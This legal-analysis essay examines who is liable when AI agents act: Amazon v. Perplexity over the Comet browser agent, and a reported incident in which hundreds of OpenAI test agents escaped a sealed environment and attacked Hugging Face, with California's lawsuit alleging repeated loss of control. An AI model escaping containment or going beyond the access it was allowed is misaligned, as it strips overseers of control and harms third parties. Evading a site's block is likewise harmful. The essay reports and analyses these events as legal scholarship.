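When an AI agent signs in to a customer's account and shops for her, either the customer or the company behind the agent could be considered the one accessing the store's computers. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on which it is. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon for its users, under a federal anti-hacking statute. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court that Amazon would probably lose, because the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and the AI agent was her tool. Perplexity's lawyers came from Quinn Emanuel, the firm that had defended Heppner and wants courts to treat AI platforms as tools.

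At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a less flattering analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

### Screenshots out, instructions back

Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, is a web browser that runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does. It comes with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose the woman in the kettle example uses Comet and asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser loads an Amazon page on her computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction. The browser carries out the instruction and requests another page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket.

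Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with her computer, while Perplexity's servers receive pictures of her screen. Smith took the clearest description of this arrangement from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. An amicus brief is an argument from a non-party to the case, and this one supported Perplexity.

Amazon had already objected to an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", in November 2024. The feature bought things on Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop sending AI agents to the store until the companies reached terms, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarises Amazon's complaint. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet operating in its store.

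A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had passed itself off as Google Chrome. Amazon wanted the string to show when the Assistant was active, which would also have let Amazon block it. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon blocked the Assistant anyway, and Perplexity then released an update that got round the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity altered the string knowingly. Perplexity says Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that threatens Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

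In its public statement, Amazon compared AI shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it said work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It argued that Comet should do the same. The comparison fits "Buy with Pro" well, since Perplexity held the accounts and placed the orders. It fits Comet less well, because the customer shops through her own account and browser. Perplexity compared Comet with Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Unlike Comet, however, Safari does not choose which product to buy.

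### What the hacking statute forbids

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984 to protect government computers and some financial data. It has since extended the law to any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which covers practically everything connected to the internet. The provision Amazon relied on makes it a crime to intentionally access such a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. A victim can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. A 1987 California statute also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed".

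The federal statute does not define "access" or "authorization". The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's rules forbade searches for private purposes, but he had permission to use the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his access. Its "gates-up-or-down" test asked whether he was allowed into that part of the computer, regardless of his reasons. The Court noted that if breaking rules about purpose were enough, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

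IAPP's article is too quick to argue that Amazon's federal claims cannot survive *Van Buren*, on the ground that the statute was not designed for breaches of contract. Amazon had told Perplexity directly to stay out and had put up a technical block, which looks more like a lowered gate than a clause in a website's terms. The justices also left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can.

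### The key to a friend's deposit box

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time to build tools to detect and block Comet.

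Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered users a reward for recruiting friends and, when they agreed, sent those friends messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The judges held that Power could at first have thought its users' permission was enough, but that it broke the statute by continuing after the letter.

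They explained this with the example of a woman who lends a friend the key to her safe-deposit box. The friend arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and the bank throws him out and bans him. Still having the key doesn't entitle him to go back in.

Perplexity had its users' permission to enter their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had sent it a letter objecting. Judge Chesney therefore saw the case as similar to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had revoked its own. Perplexity argues that the user accesses Amazon herself and that Perplexity only advises her remotely. Amazon replies, in effect, that Perplexity controls the user's actions.

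Chesney's order was short and did not discuss any of this. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* criticizes her for never considering whether to treat an AI agent like a browser or like a human assistant. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr called the appeal an important case to follow, even though it concerned only a preliminary injunction. Kerr had argued in a 2016 article, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, that someone who uses another person's account on that person's behalf is authorized to do so. That approach would help Perplexity even if the company were considered the visitor, but it is hard to reconcile with the bank story.

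Chesney delayed the injunction for a week so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer delay, which the court granted. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) notes that the injunction never took effect.

### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel normally cannot overrule an earlier panel, so Smith had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not control the result. He wrote that the cases differed "in several respects" but set out only one: the earlier judges had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether that access was authorized. He admitted that their description implied that Power had accessed them. He could have drawn a stronger distinction, because Power's own computers had been connecting to Facebook, which is why blocking their address made sense.

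Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded the data Facebook sent to people as they used the site normally, then passed it to BrandTotal. The judge held that the extension was not accessing Facebook's servers, since it only collected data that had already reached the user. Smith thought this comparison was imperfect too, because the Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively. Since he found neither comparison good enough, he turned to the words of the statute.

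The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith read that word to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from the federal chapter on firearms that includes companies. Congress's general definitions are much the same. Smith reasoned that the Assistant is neither an individual nor a company, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. Smith held that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

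Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, resolving any ambiguity against liability even in a civil suit. He worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon at the request of Comet's users, prosecutors might charge those users with conspiracy or aiding the crime. He doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to that. This concern has some force, but it would have applied equally to the people who clicked on Power's promotion, and the earlier panel still found Power liable.

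After deciding that Amazon would probably lose, the judges gave little weight to the harm it feared. Amazon had said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith found this harm vague and was unsure how much customers would blame the Assistant after choosing to use it. Amazon's security expert had been unable to reproduce all the alleged dangers, according to Perplexity, and only one of his examples involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

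Smith stressed that his decision covered only "access" under the statute, based on the evidence in this case and the technology as the parties had described it. He wrote that the court was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and that Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. He also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

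### Was it the word or the wiring?

The most quoted sentence in the opinion, which describes the Assistant as a tool and not a person, had very little bearing on the outcome. Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant, and the definition of "whoever" that Smith cited expressly includes companies. It would have been just as consistent to hold that the Assistant was a tool and that Perplexity was using it.

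The product's architecture mattered much more. Perplexity's computers do not contact Amazon's, and EFF, which welcomed the ruling, praised it for getting the technical facts right. But the architecture cannot be the whole explanation either. Hackers often break into a computer by taking control of a stranger's machine and sending commands through it. The victim's server communicates only with the stranger's machine, but no court would say that the stranger did the hacking. Similarly, a technician who remotely controls a customer's computer and clicks through her bank account has surely accessed the bank's computers.

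An American court accepted this kind of reasoning when it treated the salvors' remote-controlled work on the *Central America* as a visit to the wreck. Perplexity's servers are in some ways like the salvors, because they process pictures and send back directions.

Comet differs from these cases because the user asked for the task. The stranger with the hijacked computer asked for nothing, and the salvors were working for themselves. Comet's user opened the browser, had a right to use the account, and told the Assistant to do "specific acts on Amazon.com", as Smith put it. The ruling makes the most sense if the architecture mattered because it showed that Perplexity did not go in by itself, and the user's instruction mattered because it showed that someone else had decided to go in. The opinion would be a better guide for later judges if it had explained how much each mattered.

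The reasoning is weaker under the California statute, which a person can break by causing access. Perplexity's instructions are a cause of nearly every page the Assistant opens. Smith replied that the person who causes the access is still the user, but the user and Perplexity could both cause the same access. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, is delighted with the decision and had called Chesney's "shockingly poor", but he too notes that the California statute is broader. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of it.

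The result also made Comet's alleged disguise irrelevant. Pretending to be Chrome and getting around a block are evidence that a visitor knew it was unwelcome, so they bear on whether the visit was authorized. But if Perplexity never visited, it needed no authorization.

### Who presses the button

Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's post with his own comments, was reminded of a copyright case he uses to teach students how hard it is to say who does what online. The cable company Cablevision offered customers a video recorder that it kept in its own building. When a customer pressed "record" on a remote control at home, Cablevision's servers stored the programme. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that the customer had made the copy.

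The judges in that case compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers operate its photocopier. They distinguished asking an employee to make a copy, where the employee chooses to press the button, from giving a command to a machine that "automatically obeys". The machine's location made little difference to them, because a customer with a recorder under the television does the same thing.

The courts in *Cablevision* and *Perplexity* both treated the user as the one who acted, but their reasoning would point to different answers if the AI agent did not run on the user's computer. Many agents work in a browser on the developer's computers, as OpenAI's Operator did when it came out in 2025. If the woman with the kettle used one of those, the shop would be exchanging data with the developer's servers. The fact that Smith relied on most would be missing, and *Power Ventures* would fit much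 better. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists direct contact between servers as a situation the ruling leaves open. But under the approach in *Cablevision*, the woman would still be the one who acted, since she gave the same command.

*Cablevision* is more persuasive in this disagreement when the user's command determines what happens. It would be strange if the browser's location, which a shopper would never notice, determined whether her request amounted to hacking by the developer. Still, the location is easy to prove, and developers can plan around it.

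*Cablevision* is less helpful when the software makes choices. A video recorder stores the programme the customer picked. The woman asked for an electric kettle under $40 without naming a shop, so if the assistant went to Amazon, she did not choose Amazon. An AI agent that compares shops and picks one behaves more like the copy shop's employee than its photocopier, although it is not a person. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a case about a service that relayed television over the internet, Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction in dissent between a copy shop and a video-on-demand service, which also responds automatically to customers but selects what they can watch. The majority held Aereo liable even though its customers chose the programmes, because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976.

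The statute also raises a difficulty about intent, because it covers only someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer. The woman may not know that her assistant has gone to Amazon, and nobody at Perplexity knows that she wants a kettle. At the hearing the judges asked whether the company had the necessary intent, and Perplexity argued that any intent the Assistant might have should count as the user's. That argument works for a user who types "buy this on Amazon". If the user names no shop, a court might find that nobody intentionally accessed Amazon, much as nobody in *Quoine* knew about the mistaken trades when the programs made them. The court could instead look to the developer's decision to build software that visits shops which have told the developer to keep it away. This second approach seems preferable where the developer has received a letter saying so, because then somebody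 does know and can act on it. Intent would be even harder to find if an AI agent entered a computer no user had ever wanted it to visit, as happened at Hugging Face.

Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats for Hannah Montana concerts. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software, and RMG helped by relaying their requests through a range of internet addresses that were harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several grounds. Goldman expects later courts to look closely at what an AI agent's provider does for its users and, at some "undefined and currently invisible line", to start treating the provider as the one acting. He thinks this could reconcile the cases, but with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

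### Contract and trespass

In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The case went back to Chesney.

Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. Because the August decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, new evidence about how Comet works could change the outcome without any change in the law. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contact its own, that would undermine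 the main factual premise of the August decision.

The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that Muse uses without reading. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

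That phrase points to contract law, which both of Amazon's September moves relied on. Smith had noted that his decision did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A contract claim does not depend on who "accessed" a computer, and breaking a contract is not a crime, so lenity does not apply. The difference mattered for the data company hiQ, which won a preliminary ruling in the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. A trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

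Suing Perplexity for breach of contract is difficult because Amazon's terms bind only those who accept them. These are mainly Amazon's customers, though Perplexity may also have accepted the terms, for example when it set up the "Buy with Pro" accounts. If it didn't, Amazon could claim that Perplexity knowingly induced customers to break their contracts. The letters and Perplexity's evasion of the block would again be useful evidence for that claim.

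Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property and that American courts have applied to computers. In 2000 a federal judge in California used it to stop Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, from sending about 100,000 automated requests a day to eBay. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court required damage to the computer system or interference with how it worked. A former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, which distracted them but did not harm the computers. An assistant that opens a few dozen pages to buy a kettle puts about as much strain on Amazon's computers as a person does, so Amazon would have to show harm from the combined effect of many assistants, or prove a security problem.

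Goldman sees a policy conflict behind these claims. If websites can bar visitors just by writing terms, people could become liable for breaches they never knew about. But Amazon had made it very clear that it did not want AI agents in its store, and a business that has to fend off hostile traffic needs some legal support for deciding whom to exclude. The briefs reflect the same division. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supported Perplexity, and the Knight Institute said in a statement on the ruling that it had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-crime laws. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers, whose members run the websites that AI agents visit, also filed briefs.

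### What the customer takes on

A ruling that the customer is the one who enters the shop protects the developer by shifting attention to the customer. The woman with the kettle agreed to the shop's terms, which forbid automated buying, and her assistant broke them. The shop probably wouldn't sue her over one kettle, but it could close her account, cutting her off from her order history and any subscriptions or digital purchases attached to it.

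Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Comet's users. Those users have permission to use their own accounts, and under *Van Buren* a person who is allowed to open a file does not become a hacker by opening it in a forbidden way. The Ninth Circuit also said in *Power Ventures* that violating a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to count as hacking. A user who kept sending an assistant to Amazon after it closed her account would face more legal risk, because she would no longer have permission herself.

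The shop might also quote the ruling against her in the dispute over the stovetop kettle, arguing that if she entered the store, she also placed the order. But Smith's ruling was limited to interpreting one word in a computer-crime statute, so it should not prove that she placed the order. The electronic transactions statutes give the shop better authority for that claim. She could still argue that the deployer is answerable to her for buying the wrong kettle, because deciding who entered Amazon's computers does not decide who pays for the assistant's mistakes.

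## The Hugging Face break-in and the comparison with employees

Comet's user had asked it to do something on Amazon, which helped the Ninth Circuit treat the visit as hers. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running security tests on experimental models in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

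If human employees had done this during a security exercise, Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was liable for their wrongs, however careful its managers had been. That argument is harder to make about software.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. Public nuisance law allows claims against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right that the whole public shares.

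Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their usual safeguards removed, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

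California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Some press reports also mention damages, but the complaint's title page does not list them, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case.

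OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting AI agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The first point could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every major lab knows about the problem, it is harder to call a particular instance unforeseeable.

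In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three manufacturers liable for public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers, and made them pay towards removing it. But the lead was already in the houses, whereas much of what Bonta fears, such as AI agents interfering with power grids or hospitals, has not happened. He will therefore have to show that the risk itself interferes with the public's rights.

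Both claims are about OpenAI's own decisions, and neither depends on classifying the AI agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta did compare AI with other products at a press conference, saying that companies must not build or test dangerous things without safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." The comparison fits the law only loosely, because strict product liability generally applies to those who sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was still experimenting with these models. That is one reason to compare the agents with employees instead.

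### Why an employer pays

In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Supreme Court held a city liable for a rape that a police officer committed on duty. The court gave three reasons for vicarious liability: employers who have to pay will try to prevent a repetition, victims are more likely to be compensated, and those who benefit from an enterprise should bear the losses it causes.

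All three apply to OpenAI. It can redesign its tests, which Hugging Face cannot. It has far more money than any engineer who set up the environment badly. It also ran the tests for its own benefit, while Hugging Face got nothing from them.

The argument about spreading losses may fail for the worst accidents. In November four advocacy groups filed a separate suit against OpenAI and four other developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An employer can't spread a loss that nobody will insure. The break-in was much smaller, so this objection weighs against relying on liability alone but doesn't excuse OpenAI here.

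### Who controlled the work

Vicarious liability normally covers employees but not independent contractors. The main test, as for the sculptor in *Reid*, is whether the employer has the right to control how the work is done. Judges also consider who supplied the tools and the workplace, how long the relationship lasted, and whether the work was part of the employer's regular business.

Under this test, OpenAI strongly resembles an employer. It trained the models, set the tasks, supplied the computers and could switch everything off, which is more power than any employer has over a human being. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "lost control" does not weaken the comparison, because the test concerns the right to control. A haulage firm still employs a driver who has stopped answering his phone.

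The test is harder to apply when several companies share control. English judges faced a similar difficulty in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), where a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who then injured someone. The hirers had told the driver which cargo to move, but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, even though its contract with the hirers said that the driver was their servant. By that reasoning, the woman who told her shopping assistant to buy a kettle would resemble the hirers, because she chose what to buy and the deployer or developer decided how the assistant worked.

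A contract would not necessarily change that for her brother, since he never signed it. Between companies, contracts matter a great deal. In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it had nobody to pass liability on to.

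### Detour or frolic

An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if they fall within the scope of employment. The distinction comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case in which a horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian. The driver may have gone out of his way to see a friend. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

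An employee who disobeys instructions may still be on a detour, for which the employer is liable, rather than a frolic, for which it is not. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver cut across a rival's bus and overturned it, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he had done it to win passengers, which was his job. By contrast, in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Handling the data was part of his work, but he leaked it to punish Morrisons for disciplining him.

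The break-in looks more like *Limpus*. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, the system attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of its assigned objective, and nobody has suggested that it had a grudge. OpenAI could reply that it had told the AI agents to work inside a closed environment and that leaving that environment was a different activity, but the bus company in *Limpus* was liable even though it had forbidden what its driver did.

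The comparison with employees is awkward because the scope-of-employment test depends on the employee's purpose. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment when it occurs within an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A court would have to decide whether a program's objective is enough like an intention to apply this test.

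Judge Henry Friendly offered a way round that problem in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard sailor returning drunk from shore leave turned some valves on a floating dry dock, and the dock partly sank with his ship in it. Although the sailor was not serving any Coast Guard purpose, Friendly held the government liable because a business must answer for accidents that "may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". California judges similarly ask whether the conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to count the loss as a cost of the business.

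OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" when disclosing it in July. That description helps the company with the first break-in, but each later one would be less startling. A laboratory that removes safeguards from models with advanced hacking abilities can also expect that any failure may well involve hacking.

### An employer without a wrongdoer

So far the comparison favours Hugging Face. The difficulty is that the employee must have committed a wrong, which lawyers usually take for granted. A program cannot commit a wrong because it has no legal duties to breach.

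The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce set out this obstacle in a Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It published the statement on 7 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, which has Ministry of Justice support (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its statements do not bind courts, but courts have widely cited its earlier ones on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

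The taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable. AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. If an OpenAI engineer negligently left a gap in the test environment, the company would be vicariously liable. But Hugging Face would then have to prove that somebody was careless, a requirement that the comparison between software and employees was meant to avoid.

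The problem could be that the software can't be sued, or that it did nothing legally wrong. Cardozo, who wrote *MacPherson*, distinguished these two kinds of problem in *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928). A man driving for his employer had injured his wife, and New York law at the time did not let a wife sue her husband. Cardozo held that she could still sue the employer, because her husband's act was unlawful even though he was immune from her claim.

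*Schubert* therefore answers the narrower objection, that an AI agent cannot be a defendant. It doesn't answer the broader one, because the husband had a duty to drive carefully and an AI agent has no duties. To overcome the broader objection, a judge would have to hold that an AI agent's conduct counts as wrongful if it would have been wrongful for a human. That is a bigger step than Cardozo took, though perhaps not an enormous one.

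### What English law offers instead

The taskforce thinks the gap matters less than it seems, because other rules can make the companies directly liable. One is the non-delegable duty, which requires a person to make sure that others are protected, even if someone else does the work. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers owe one to their staff. In the taskforce's example, a hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

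A non-delegable duty protects a patient almost as well as vicarious liability, but it probably won't help Hugging Face. The leading English decision, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered brain damage during a swimming lesson that her school had left to a contractor. The judges stressed that she was vulnerable and already in the school's care, whereas Hugging Face had no involvement in the tests. English law also recognises non-delegable duties for some unusually hazardous work, and *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists operations on a highway that endanger the people using it. To rely on that example, Hugging Face would have to argue that the internet is sufficiently similar to a highway.

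The taskforce expects negligence law to decide most cases that a contract doesn't. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as considering it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

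The taskforce reaches that view partly by comparing AI with a child. If an adult carelessly gives a child the means to do damage, the child's choice does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. For criminal misuse of AI, the taskforce prefers a comparison with a knife. A knife maker knows that some customers will stab people but is not normally liable, because the criminal made an independent decision. A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison because a misused model could cause much more widespread harm. The break-in involved no criminal customer, so the comparison with a child is the relevant one, and it favours Hugging Face.

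The taskforce's position on autonomy is less settled than the "highly likely" passage suggests. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. These views can both be true, because a company that lets software act alone takes on more responsibility for it, but it also becomes harder to prove that anyone should have predicted a particular act.

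On the facts California alleges, this difficulty looks manageable. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and in the weeks before the break-in it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had already got out. Records should also help. If the defendant's own breach has left a gap in the evidence, for example because a developer failed to keep logs it should have kept of what a system did, English judges may read the evidence in the claimant's favour.

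The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than foreseeability. Courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood around them. Hugging Face can argue that the AI agents entered its own computers, which puts it in a better position than those businesses. Its customers might have a weaker claim if they lost only time and money.

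### Proposals to treat software like staff

Several American scholars would rather extend vicarious liability than rely on proof of carelessness. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposes that courts treat an AI system like a legal agent or employee whose principal pays for the harm it does, even without proof of fault. She sees the software as an instrument with no legal personality and uses the comparison to hold the people behind it liable.

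In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company should then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if the algorithm were a human employee. Diamantis worries that companies can otherwise automate work to escape liability they would face if a person had caused the same harm. OpenAI would meet both conditions during its own evaluation. For a shopping assistant, the user, the deployer and the developer all have some control and all benefit, so a court would need something like the crane case to choose between them.

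Neither proposal fully explains how to decide whether the software did wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They point out that the law often judges people by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by their state of mind. A court could judge software the same way, or presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, and hold the people and companies that design and use it liable. They also argue that replacing a human with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

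The break-in fits Ayres and Balkin's argument. Companies often hire human security testers to attack agreed targets. If a tester broke into a stranger's servers to finish the exercise, the tester would plainly have done wrong, and the employer would have a hard time calling it a frolic. On their view, OpenAI should not be better off because its testers were software.

Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" proposal treats a system's design as evidence of how careful its makers and users were, so courts need not decide whether the software itself did wrong. Bonta has framed California's case in a similar way, emphasizing missing safeguards and poor monitoring. The drawback is that a claimant must again prove human fault.

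One objection to treating software as staff is that vicarious liability normally adds to penalties that employees already face, and a court cannot usefully fine or dismiss a program, as Kolt pointed out. This seems a reason to put more pressure on the company, since only the company can respond to it. A more serious objection is that asking how a reasonable person would have behaved may not help a judge when many AI agents act together. Ayres and Balkin's approach is easy to apply to a security tester because humans do that job, but no human does what hundreds of agents do together in an afternoon.

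Comparing the AI agents to a rogue employee may also lead jurors to focus on what the agents wanted and pay too little attention to who left the gap in the environment. This would be an example of "dispositionism", the habit of explaining behaviour by character and neglecting the situation. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* challenges the conventional view that an AI system's autonomy makes it hard to attribute its actions to developers or operators, and argues for closer scrutiny of the wider set of people and organisations around the system.

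Diamantis's test combined with Ayres and Balkin's standard seems the most workable of these proposals, at least where one company built, ran and profited from the system. But it would change the law, and a trial judge bound by the existing definition of an employee could not easily adopt it.

### Cattle, tigers and reservoirs

The comparison with employees fails because an AI agent cannot commit a wrong. An animal cannot commit one either, but the law can still hold its keeper liable. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls someone. The keeper of a pet or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if the keeper knows or has reason to know that the particular animal is unusually dangerous, which is often called the one-bite rule. Owners of cattle are often strictly liable for damage the animals cause when they stray onto a neighbour's land.

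Straying cattle are a good comparison for the break-in, because in both cases the harm comes from entering a place without any right to be there. The rule about dogs is also relevant. OpenAI has lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times, so even if a court allowed it one free bite, it would already have used it, depending on how many of those incidents came before the break-in.

The comparison with animals is weaker on design, because a dog's owner did not design the dog, whereas OpenAI decided what its models would learn and which safeguards to remove. If anything, a developer has less excuse than a dog owner. The rules for animals also deal mainly with physical harm, which data breaches usually don't cause. They are most useful as a reply to the claim that strict liability for something that acts by itself but is not a person would be unprecedented.

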